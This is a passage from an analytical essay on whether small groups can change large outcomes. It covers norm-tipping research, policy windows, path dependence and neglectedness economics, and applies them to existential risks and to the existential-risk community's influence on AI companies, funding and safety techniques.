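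Some reluctance to change helps the minority, because people who have just learned the new name are surrounded by people using the old one. If they conform immediately, they forget the new name before they can pass it on. If they are slower to conform, they keep using both names, and the new one spreads. Extreme reluctance leaves both names in use indefinitely.

The other reason is the size of the groups people meet in. When everyone in a group must know a name before the group can agree on it, a larger group is less likely to agree on the minority's name, but each agreement converts more people at once. In these simulations, a minority did better in very small or very large groups than in medium-sized ones.

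Iacopini and colleagues acknowledge that these results all come from one theoretical model. They leave the case of two committed minorities pushing different new customs for later work. This is a serious gap for understanding politics, where a campaign usually faces equally determined opponents. None of these studies includes people who will never give up the old custom, and even a few such people would make complete victory impossible.

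*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) studies how long a change takes. It simulates a committed minority who move around a network while everybody else copies the majority of their neighbours. In many versions of the simulation, the minority always won eventually, and moving around more sped this up the most. The simulation is too abstract to show whether winning would take months or decades, which matters to a group with a deadline.

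### How many people is that?

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed after 3.5% of the population took part in its largest event. This became the best-known figure for political movements, and activists began to treat it as a target.

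Chenoweth has since published several cautions about the figure. It describes past campaigns and doesn't guarantee that future ones will succeed. It comes from attempts to remove governments, so it may not apply to a campaign for a new law. Two campaigns that passed 3.5% failed, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, and most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached that level. A group also can't expect to win just by assembling the required number. Millions of people join a protest partly because many others already sympathise with it and because it looks likely to succeed.

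Each of these shares amounts to a very large number of people in a national population. The table uses populations of 340 million for the United States and 69 million for the United Kingdom. Its last column shows the largest population in which 500 people would make up the required share.

| Share | Source | United States | United Kingdom | Population that 500 people could tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
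| 0.3% (1 in 327) | Iacopini and colleagues | 1 million | 0.2 million | 164,000 |
| 3.5% | Chenoweth | 12 million | 2.4 million | 14,000 |
| 10% | Xie and colleagues | 34 million | 7 million | 5,000 |
| 25% | Centola and colleagues | 85 million | 17 million | 2,000 |

A few hundred people therefore can't change a country by being a committed minority of it. Even in the most favourable simulation, the minority would need a million Americans. But 500 people could be a quarter of an academic field or a profession, so they might change its customs.

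Sometimes a group can create its own small population. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes foot-binding in China, which the government began trying to abolish in 1665. Those efforts failed, but from the 1910s women in northern and central China abandoned the practice within about thirty years. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that parents had continued binding their daughters' feet because a daughter with unbound feet would struggle to find a husband. Reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. An association only needed enough families to supply each other with husbands and wives, which is far fewer than a quarter of China's population. In explaining the decline, the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill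 Gates give more weight to cheap factory cloth, which reduced the value of the handwork that girls with bound feet did at home.

### Persuading the few who decide

Small groups can also approach the people who make decisions for a large population instead of persuading the population itself. A bill in the US Congress needs 218 votes in the House of Representatives if every member votes, usually 60 in the Senate to overcome delaying tactics, and the president's signature. That is 279 people in a country of 340 million. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices can decide a case, and a single official can often settle the details of a regulation.

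Legislators are short of time and expertise, so outsiders can help them. The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, rather than change opponents' minds. A legislator who cares about twenty issues may have staff for only five. Three or four knowledgeable people can supply the research, draft wording and answers to likely objections that let the legislator work on a sixth.

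But access to powerful people doesn't guarantee a large impact. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He and two colleagues persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, and an economist who knew Roosevelt delivered it. Roosevelt set up a committee within days, but its first grant for experiments was only $6,000. The American programme became serious about two years later, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible. The letter may therefore have hastened the bomb by very little.

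Decision-makers also hear from many other people, so a group's access matters most on questions that few others have raised. Officials still depend on voters, parties and budgets, and these stabilising forces can undo a decision after the official who made it has left.

### Having an idea ready for a crisis

In the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman wrote that the job of people like him was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until politicians needed one in a crisis. Ngo cited this view in 2018.

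Milton Friedman's own work shows how long it can take for governments to adopt an idea. In 1953 he published an argument that governments should let markets set exchange rates instead of fixing them. Few governments were interested. When the system of fixed rates broke down in the early 1970s, governments first tried new fixed rates. Those failed too, and by 1973 the major currencies were floating. Friedman's work made floating rates more respectable, but governments might have ended up with them without it.

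The political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. He described three mostly independent streams: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists are developing, and political events such as elections and changes in public mood. A major change becomes likely when all three come together, an opportunity Kingdon called a policy window. He used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who use this window to attach their proposal to a pressing problem.

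One of his cases concerned health maintenance organisations, which provide medical care for a fixed fee paid in advance. In 1970 the Nixon administration was looking for a way to control the rising cost of public health insurance. Paul Ellwood, a doctor from Minnesota, met health officials and proposed that the government encourage these organisations. Nixon adopted the idea in 1971, and Congress passed a law to support it in 1973. Ellwood contributed a worked-out proposal and a new name for prepaid plans, which had existed for decades. He offered them when the problem and the political demand for an answer already existed.

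This route needs very few people, but they may have to wait. If a suitable crisis has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one is 40% within ten years and 64% within twenty. A group must keep its experts and funding for that long. It must also finish its proposal beforehand, because windows often close quickly and rivals will have their own proposals. Kingdon found that, long before a window opens, specialists usually drop ideas that look impractical, cost too much or conflict with accepted values.

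### Being there at the start

A few people can have a lasting influence if they make choices that many others later build on. A simple probability model shows why timing matters. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that could be anywhere between 0 and 100%, with an average of 50% across many runs.

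If someone adds an extra red ball at the start, the average final share of red rises from 50% to 67%. If they wait until the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, the same extra ball raises the average only to about 50.05%. The early ball has more than three hundred times as much effect because every later draw builds on it.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a similar pattern in people's taste in music. They let more than 14,000 participants listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. They split some of the participants into eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. Macy and Evtushenko cite the study as evidence that early choices can determine collective outcomes. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did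 well.

Technical standards can last a long time. George Stephenson built early British railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width he took from local coal lines. Isambard Kingdom Brunel later used a much wider track, and his trains were faster in official trials in 1845. But Britain already had about seven times as much of the narrower track, so Parliament chose that width for most new lines. More than half of the world's railways use it today.

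Stephenson's choice of rail gauge was persistent and highly contingent, but its significance was fairly low because trains run well on other gauges too. This may be a common pattern, since people have little reason to replace an arbitrary standard that works but a strong reason to replace one that causes great harm. Founders therefore have the most impact when a choice matters a great deal and is very hard to reverse.

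The US Constitution meets both conditions. The fifty-five delegates who helped draft it in 1787 gave every state two senators. California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators, and no amendment can take away a state's equal vote without its consent. The delegates had been sent by their states, so they were not outsiders. They also had to satisfy the small states, so a different fifty-five people might have reached much the same compromise.

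### Ngo's two forces

In a talk he published in 2025, Ngo proposed that two forces are shaping the world. Technology greatly increases the returns to talent, while growing bureaucracy slows most things down. He warned that he was far outside his expertise, and he didn't offer the idea as a solution to his 2018 puzzle. But the idea would explain both halves of the puzzle, because technology would let a few exceptional people affect billions, while rules and reviews would prevent most other people from changing much.

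As evidence about talent, Ngo noted that the telephone took about 75 years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took a tiny fraction of that. He also compared two generations of Americans and found that an extra IQ point went with roughly twice as much additional income in the later one. For bureaucracy, he cited government spending, the number of pages of new regulation, and a three-year environmental review of New York's congestion charge.

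Most of the evidence about talent concerns success, so Ngo's own 2018 argument about replaceability can be raised against it. Faster communication may make innovators easier to replace, because their competitors hear about new ideas sooner. The income comparison is also doubtful. A commenter replied that the later generation spent longer in education, which lowers earnings at first and makes them rise faster later. The analyst who produced the original figures thought the estimate for the later generation was too high.

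Ngo also argued that American growth had been twice as high as Europe's over the previous twenty years, basically because of regulation. Another commenter pointed out that most of the gap came from population growth. Between 2000 and 2022, the American economy grew by about 55% and its population by about 20%, while the European Union's economy grew by about 35% and its population by about 5%. Output per person therefore rose by 29% in both places (1.55 / 1.20 and 1.35 / 1.05), which left almost no gap in growth per person for regulation to explain.

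The comparison has since become more favourable to Ngo. In 2024 the European Central Bank reported that output per hour had risen almost 7% in the United States since late 2019, but only about 1% in the euro area. Europe also suffered much more from the loss of Russian gas in that period, so regulation is only one possible cause.

Ngo's measures of bureaucracy have problems too. He withdrew a claim about the number of government employees, and he suggested that American government spending was about 50% of the economy, when it is nearer 40%. New pages of regulation can replace or repeal old ones, so counting them doesn't show how many rules are in force. New York's congestion charge did start in January 2025, after the state's governor had paused it. Large projects in rich countries do often take longer than they once did, but that is a narrower claim than his.

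The proposal also doesn't fit the timing well. If bureaucracy has kept growing, American productivity shouldn't have sped up after 2019. If technology makes small groups powerful, they should have mattered much less in the past, yet the abolition committee was influential with only printing presses and horses. A few famous cases can't settle this, though.

Finally, bureaucracy can give small groups power as well as hold them back. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson argued that stable societies gradually accumulate organised interests, each of which defends its own privileges and slows the economy down. On this account, small groups are partly responsible for how slowly large-scale change happens. Every additional review or consultation gives somebody a chance to object. In the United States, a few residents with a good lawyer have often delayed a railway or a power line for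 years by challenging its environmental review, even when most people in the area wanted it built.

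## What makes existential risk different from other large problems?

Four features of existential risk may let a few people affect it more than they could affect wages or schooling. First, safety from extinction benefits everyone, including people not yet born, so nobody has enough reason to pay for it. Second, some of the risks depend on the decisions of very few people. Third, preventing a catastrophe may not require millions of people to change how they live. Fourth, few people have worked on the problem, so some of the easiest improvements may still be available. Asteroids fit this description well, climate change fits it poorly, and nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI fall in between.

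### A public good for people who don't exist yet

A public good benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Street lighting is a local example. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* describes safety from existential risk as a global public good. A country that diverts an asteroid protects every other country too, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Even a world government that counted only living people would receive only a small fraction of the benefit, because most of the people who would benefit haven't been born.

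That fraction could be tiny. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is that the Earth alone could support another ten million billion human lives. The 340 million Americans alive today would then be about three of every hundred million people who benefit. This calculation counts the chance to exist as a benefit, which some philosophers reject.

In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh notes that future people can't vote, sue or buy insurance against our mistakes. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) argues that reducing existential risk combines the difficulties of global cooperation with those of planning for later generations.

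However, people alive today already have strong selfish reasons to prevent their own extinction. Leigh reports that in a 2025 analysis, the economist Charles Jones asked how much a society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI if it cared nothing about future generations. Some versions of his model justify spending 1% of national income every year, and his main selfish version justifies more than 8%.

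A single large country could also gain by paying for everyone's protection. A programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand would save, on average, 34,000 American lives. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million when they assess new rules, so the benefit to Americans alone would be about $340 billion. By Olson's reasoning, the United States should pay for any such programme that costs less than that, even if no other country contributes. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have similarly argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify far more government spending on catastrophic risks.

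The public-goods argument therefore can't fully explain why governments spend so little. Leigh suggests other reasons: the probabilities are uncertain, voters gain almost nothing by studying the subject, and a government that prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to. But these reasons also apply to flood defences. And while the public-goods argument explains why useful work remains undone, it doesn't show that a small group can do it. Peace between great powers is a global public good too, and nobody expects a few hundred people to secure it.

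### How few people create the danger

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads in January 2025, nearly 90% of which belonged to the United States and Russia. Only the president can order an American nuclear strike. A group that wants to reduce the risk of nuclear war can therefore concentrate on a few hundred officials and advisers, whereas improving children's diets requires reaching millions of parents.

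In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) recall that President Kennedy predicted perhaps 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s. By some estimates, up to 56 countries have at some time been capable of starting a weapons programme. Only ten have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, leaving nine nuclear powers. Beard and Bronson partly credit scientists and protest movements for this limited spread. Alliances probably mattered too, since countries such as Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection.

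The number of actors matters because one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each actor with the necessary means has a 1% chance of causing one in a given year. With nine actors, the chance that at least one will do so is 8.6%. If a group persuades eight of them not to, the chance falls to 1%. With a thousand actors, a catastrophe is almost certain, and even if the group persuades 900 of them, the chance is still 63%. Persuading most of the actors is therefore much more useful when there are only a few.

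Even a small number of decision-makers can be hard to influence. Heads of government have strong reasons to keep their nuclear weapons, and they make many of the relevant decisions in secret. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the commander of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and an officer named Vasily Arkhipov talked him out of it. Arkhipov may have prevented a nuclear war, but no campaign group could have reached him, and the incident remained largely unknown until 2002.

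Physics also limits the number of nuclear powers. As Bostrom points out, a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare and expensive to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that is easy to make, extremely destructive and impossible to defend against. If somebody invented such a technology, controlling a few governments would no longer be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

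Biotechnology could move in that direction. In an Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh mentions researchers who recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA in about six months for roughly $100,000. So far, few people who wanted to cause mass death this way have had the ability. Leigh cites a study that found that, between 1970 and 2019, there were 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents, which killed nine people in total. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson argued in 2020 that well-resourced actors, though much rarer than lone attackers, may pose the greater danger because they are more likely to complete every step of an attack. But they acknowledged that easier technology could change this.

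Perhaps a dozen companies, most of them American or Chinese, can build the most advanced AI systems, because training one requires so much money and computing power. Some of these companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify those models. Regulating these companies might control the newest systems, but it would do less about capabilities that had already spread.

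### Preventing an event

A group that wants to prevent a catastrophe may not have to overcome the stabilising forces that Stevenson described, because it wants most people's lives to continue as before. Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers had to change the gas in refrigerators and spray cans, but their customers had to change very little.

This advantage is smaller if the danger returns every year. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe each year, which gives humanity a 90.5% chance of surviving a century. A group that halves the risk for one year raises that chance by less than 0.05 percentage points. Halving the risk permanently raises it to 95.1%, an improvement about a hundred times as large. A treaty that leaders abandon after a few years is therefore worth much less than one that lasts, and making it last may require changes in institutions and public attitudes,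 which small groups usually find difficult to achieve.

People also can't learn to prevent existential catastrophes by trial and error. A city can build a stronger barrier after a flood, but nobody can correct a mistake after human extinction. Bostrom concludes that humanity has to anticipate new dangers and take adequate precautions the first time. He doubts that many institutions can do this consistently.

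Some kinds of prevention also require mass cooperation. Bostrom thinks any country with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids by itself. But controlling the climate may need most industrial and industrialising countries, and giving up a dangerous line of research may need all of them. He adds that some future technologies might require every state to monitor each significant group or person within its borders. Such monitoring would change how billions of people live.

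### The cheapest gains come first

The remaining argument is that existential risk is neglected. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, gave a model of why this might matter. He considered fields that contain many separate problems, some much harder than others.

A hypothetical field has thirty equally useful problems. Ten cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first $10 million solves ten problems. The next ten cost $100 million in total, and the last ten cost $1 billion. Each batch brings the same benefit as the one before but costs ten times as much.

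If the difficulties are spread out fairly smoothly, total progress grows with the logarithm of effort:

B = k ln(x) + c

Here B is the benefit so far, x is the total effort, and k and c are constants. The value of the next unit of effort is the slope of this curve:

dB/dx = k / x

Every doubling of x brings the same benefit (about 0.69k), so the next dollar is worth half as much in a field twice the size. Cotton-Barratt supports the model with several observations. For example, American regulators approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug research grew exponentially. This fits the model, although he accepts that there may be other reasons for it.

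If k is the same in a field that spends $100 million and one that spends $100 billion, the next dollar does a thousand times as much good in the smaller field. This is the strongest argument for working on neglected problems, because it suggests that a few people in a small field could achieve as much as thousands elsewhere.

The thousandfold advantage depends on the shape of the curve. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of leading contributors to a field rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but closer to the square root in young ones. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* notes that Open Philanthropy usually assumes logarithmic returns to its grants, but used a flatter curve for grants recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The table applies each curve to the same two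 fields.

| How progress grows with effort | Value of the next dollar is proportional to | Advantage of the smaller field |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1 / x | 1,000 times |
| Square root | 1 / x^0.5 | 32 times |
| Curve used for GiveWell | 1 / x^0.375 | 13 times |

The last two curves show how much the result depends on an assumption that is hard to check, although they were not designed to compare entire fields. The model is also least reliable for new fields. In the formula, the first dollar spent on a problem has almost unlimited value, which is absurd. *A cause can be too neglected* discusses this difficulty, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the approximation can fail near the beginning and end of a field.

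Cotton-Barratt's model also requires that the benefits not be too heavy-tailed, which conflicts with Pace's view of the world. Pace would expect one discovery to be worth more than all the others combined, in which case progress comes in sudden jumps. For that case, Cotton-Barratt recommends a model that treats the field as a single problem of unknown difficulty. The expected benefit can still grow roughly with the logarithm of effort, but a particular group will probably achieve either almost nothing or a great deal.

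### When a problem is neglected because it is hard

The comparison above gave both fields the same k, but one problem may be much harder than the other. Tractability is the share of a problem that doubling the effort would solve. Differences in tractability can be large enough to cancel the advantage of neglectedness.

Suppose the two problems do equal harm. In the large field, doubling the effort would cost another $100 billion and solve 10% of the problem, so each extra $1 million would solve an average of 0.0001%. In the small field, doubling the effort would cost another $100 million. If doubling also solved 10% of that problem, each extra $1 million would solve an average of 0.1%. But if it solved only 0.01%, each extra $1 million would solve an average of 0.0001%, the same as in the large field.

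A thousandfold difference in tractability is a strong claim, however. Ten doublings would bring the small field's spending to about $100 billion. If each doubling solved 0.01% of the problem, all ten would solve only 0.1% of it. That may be right for a problem that nobody knows how to approach, such as reviving a frozen person. For problems with some plausible starting points, low tractability is more likely to cancel part of the advantage than all of it.

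Neglect can be evidence that a problem is hard. If other funders share a group's values and know more about the subject, they may have left the problem alone for good reason. But if they stayed away because the benefits go to foreigners or future people, their absence is much weaker evidence of difficulty. The public-goods argument is useful here because it gives a reason for neglect that is unrelated to whether the work would succeed.

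Returns don't always diminish, either. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi criticises effective altruists for assuming that returns diminish and that early gains are easy, and connects this with the complaint that they neglect large institutions. For example, a campaign that wins 49% of the votes for a new law may achieve nothing until it wins the few more it needs. Feng gives solar power as an example of S-shaped returns, which rise before they fall. Citing Bloomberg, he reports that investment in renewable energy reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Solar power still supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, so plenty of useful work remained even though the field was not neglected.

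### The search for dangerous asteroids

The search for large asteroids is the clearest example of all four features. Interest in the danger grew after 1980, when a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In 1992 a NASA working group chaired by the astronomer David Morrison proposed a systematic search. Morrison often pointed out that fewer people were looking for dangerous asteroids than worked in a single McDonald's.

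In July 1994, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. Congress then took more interest in such impacts, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to ours, and an impact by one a kilometre across could disrupt the global climate.

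The search cost about $4 million a year for most of the next decade. In 2011 astronomers estimated from infrared space telescope observations that there were 981 near-Earth asteroids of this size, of which they had found 911, or 93%. NASA had missed its deadline by a few years, but had spent only about $50 million. That figure excludes the cost of existing telescopes built for other purposes, including Air Force instruments for tracking satellites. In 2014 NASA's inspector general found that a single official was still managing the whole programme.

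None of the large asteroids astronomers have found will hit the Earth in the next century. Ord estimates that the chance of an impact by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide is about 1 in 6,000 in an average century. For the next hundred years, he puts it at 1 in 120,000, because the danger comes almost entirely from the few that haven't been found.

NASA's asteroid search was a great success, but it probably removed very little existential risk. It would have saved lives only if it had found an asteroid on course to hit us in time for people to deflect it. Better telescopes would eventually have found most of the same asteroids. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile found more than 2,000 new asteroids in about ten hours of test observations in 2025, although nearly all of them were far from the Earth's orbit. If NASA's programme brought the search forward by twenty years, the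 chance of a large impact in that period was about 1 in 30,000. The programme was still good value, because a large impact could kill billions of people.

Several things made the task unusually easy. There were only about a thousand large objects to find. An asteroid follows a predictable orbit whatever astronomers do, so finding it once gives decades of warning. The work threatened nobody's profits, and progress was easy to measure. Smaller asteroids are much harder to find. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by 2025 it had found less than half of an estimated 25,000.

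The attention asteroids received was also out of proportion to the danger. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord estimates in his book that supervolcanoes are a hundred times as likely as asteroids and comets combined to cause a civilisation-threatening catastrophe this century. Bostrom warned that money for existential risk might go to minor risks that scientists can study with familiar methods, and asteroids fit that description well.

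### Five risks compared

The table compares asteroids with four other risks. "Effort" means work to reduce the danger, so it leaves out spending on weapons or on more powerful AI.

| Risk | Main decision-makers | Current effort | Must millions of people change their behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | A few space agencies | About $280 million requested by NASA for 2025 | No |
| Nuclear war | Leaders of nine countries | Tens of millions of dollars a year from foundations, and more from governments | No |
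| Engineered pandemics | Governments and thousands of laboratories | Billions of dollars a year, mostly for pandemics in general | Not for laboratory safety, but often during an outbreak |
| AI | Perhaps a dozen companies and a few governments | About 1,100 full-time safety workers in 2025 | Not while few companies can build the most advanced systems |
| Climate change | Nearly all governments, many companies and billions of consumers | About $2.2 trillion of investment in 2025 | To a large extent, though new technology reduces the need |

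The climate figure is the International Energy Agency's estimate of investment in clean power, electricity grids, efficiency and related technology. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated the number of AI safety workers. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but the differences are large enough to be informative. The climate figure is almost 8,000 times NASA's request for asteroids.

Climate change fits the argument worst. It has many causes and many decision-makers, and vast sums already go towards reducing it. A small group may still find neglected work, such as research on a particular source of emissions, but it can't expect to have an unusually large effect on the whole problem.

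Nuclear war fits the argument about decision-makers very well, but the argument about easy gains less well. Foundations spend little on it, yet thousands of diplomats, officers and officials have worked on deterrence and arms control since the 1940s. The governments of the nine nuclear states also want to keep their weapons. They spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

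Preventing engineered pandemics includes some narrow and neglected tasks, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* quotes Ord's 2020 observation that the body responsible for the treaty against biological weapons had an annual budget of only $1.4 million. Most countries have joined that treaty, but it has no inspection system, so increasing the budget wouldn't improve safety proportionally. The number of people with the necessary skills is also likely to grow.

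AI is the most important case for the existential-risk community and one of the hardest to judge. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems and few people work full-time on making them safe, which suggests that a small group could matter a great deal. But the companies expect large profits from more powerful systems and governments see AI as a source of national strength, so safety work faces opposition that the search for asteroids did not. Nobody knows how hard the technical problem is either, and if it is very hard, a small group could lose much of its advantage.

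Asteroids and comets fit the argument best, but Ord considers them the least dangerous of the risks listed here. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. These are personal judgements that other researchers dispute. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judged that climate risk was falling and that nuclear risk had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

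### Are people alive now unusually influential?

Some people think small groups can do more about existential risk because of when they live. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". He meant that humanity is now in its most dangerous and decisive period, and may survive for a very long time if it acts wisely over the next few centuries.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2022) argues that we are probably not living at the most influential time in history. He measures a period's influence by how much good a given amount of money or work can be expected to do if people use it directly rather than investing it for later. If a future generation will be more influential, people who want to do good may do better to save their money for it.

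He supposes that a trillion trillion people are still to come. If we think of ourselves as a random selection from all of them, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Only extraordinary evidence could overcome such a low starting probability.

Mogensen (2022) replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's version of the claim is not the one Parfit made. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive long enough to produce that vast population. If we knew that, preventing extinction now would not be urgent. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it.

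A person's estimated chance of being among the most influential people ever is much higher if humanity might end early. Suppose a population is equally likely to contain ten people or a million. Each member's chance of being the most influential is about 1 in 20, because there is a 50% chance that the population has only ten members. Using the average population of about 500,000 would wrongly give 1 in 500,000. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last. The chance of being among the million most influential people is then at least 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

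One in 77,000 is still low, but ordinary evidence could overcome it. Raising the probability to 10% would take evidence about 8,600 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Starting from MacAskill's figure, it would take evidence more than a hundred million billion times as likely. However, much of Mogensen's higher probability comes from futures in which few people live after us, where it is easier to be among the most influential because there is less competition.

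MacAskill also argues that influence has grown over time. An educated European in 1600 knew little science and held many moral beliefs that we now reject, so that person had few ways to improve the distant future. If knowledge keeps growing, later generations should have more influence than we do. Mogensen answers that MacAskill's distinction between using resources directly and investing them is unclear. For example, MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of altruists as investment, but seems to count other lasting changes in values as direct work. The good that people can do by investing may have grown just as fast, in which case the trend gives no reason to wait.

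A small group could have a large effect on existential risk even if the present isn't the most influential time in history. It may be enough that people now have more influence than people did in the past, which MacAskill himself believes. If he is right, the record of earlier small groups may understate what a similar group could do today. Mogensen points out that this belief also needs strong evidence, because a person picked at random from the hundred billion or more who have ever lived would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the million most influential.

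## What has the existential-risk community changed so far?

The existential-risk community has had more influence on AI than on any other danger it works on. Its ideas, money and members helped start three of the leading AI companies. It also developed many of the safety tests those companies use and helped bring about the first American state laws on catastrophic risks from AI. The impact of these successes is harder to judge, because other people wanted some of the same results and some of the community's work made AI more powerful sooner.

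### How many people and how much money

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. He guessed each organisation's size intuitively after looking at its website, staff profiles and publications.

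The technical count may be too low. It includes only 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, because McAleese left out staff who work on safety only part of the time. One reader noticed that he keeps raising his figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true number might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. Either way, the field is small. The columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

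The field also extends beyond the existential-risk community. About 135 of the 1,100 people in it work for British, European or American government bodies. Others work at organisations such as the AI Now Institute, which focuses mainly on harms AI already causes.

*AI safety funder bulletin* gives the latest funding estimates. These estimates are often best guesses, and they include some money twice because funders give to each other.

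| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Others | About $30 million | About $50 million |
| Total | About $555 million | About $1.8 billion |

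Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 total, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so part of the expected growth comes from the commercial success of the technology that worries the community. The foundation's programme also covers subjects that have little to do with existential risk, such as AI's effects on young people.

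### Three companies founded partly out of fear

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and thought they might threaten human survival. He and Hassabis approached Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute helped to organise. Yudkowsky was among the first people to work full-time on the danger from AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had taken up the cause after reading Yudkowsky, also invested. Hassabis had wanted to build general AI for years, so he would probably have found other investors, though perhaps later.

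Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Emails made public in a later lawsuit show that they also wanted to keep Google, which had bought DeepMind, from controlling the technology. They might have started a rival to Google without reading Bostrom, but they would have had less reason to make it a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity.

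Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that he began working on AI's risks in 2016 and wondered whether to stay in the field. He decided that the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people building AI. He reasoned that a careful company could publish its safety methods and attract staff with its good practices, so that rivals would have to match it. He calls this a "race to the top". Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's biggest donors, invested about $500 million in 2022.

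Advanced AI would have arrived without any of these companies. The image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 came from the University of Toronto, and Google researchers published the design behind today's chatbots in 2017. Neither group was trying to reduce existential risk. The community had more influence over who led the field and what those leaders said about its dangers. It may also have made powerful AI arrive sooner, which is the most serious complaint against it.

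### Safety techniques now in use

Companies train chatbots partly by asking people to compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the best-known version of this method in 2017 and used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

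Those results explain why every major company adopted the technique and why it would probably have appeared without the safety researchers. Other computer scientists had trained machines on human feedback before 2017, and companies rarely neglect a method that makes a product much more useful. Christiano and his colleagues likely sped up its arrival by a few years. The technique helped make ChatGPT a success, so its earlier arrival also brought more money into AI.

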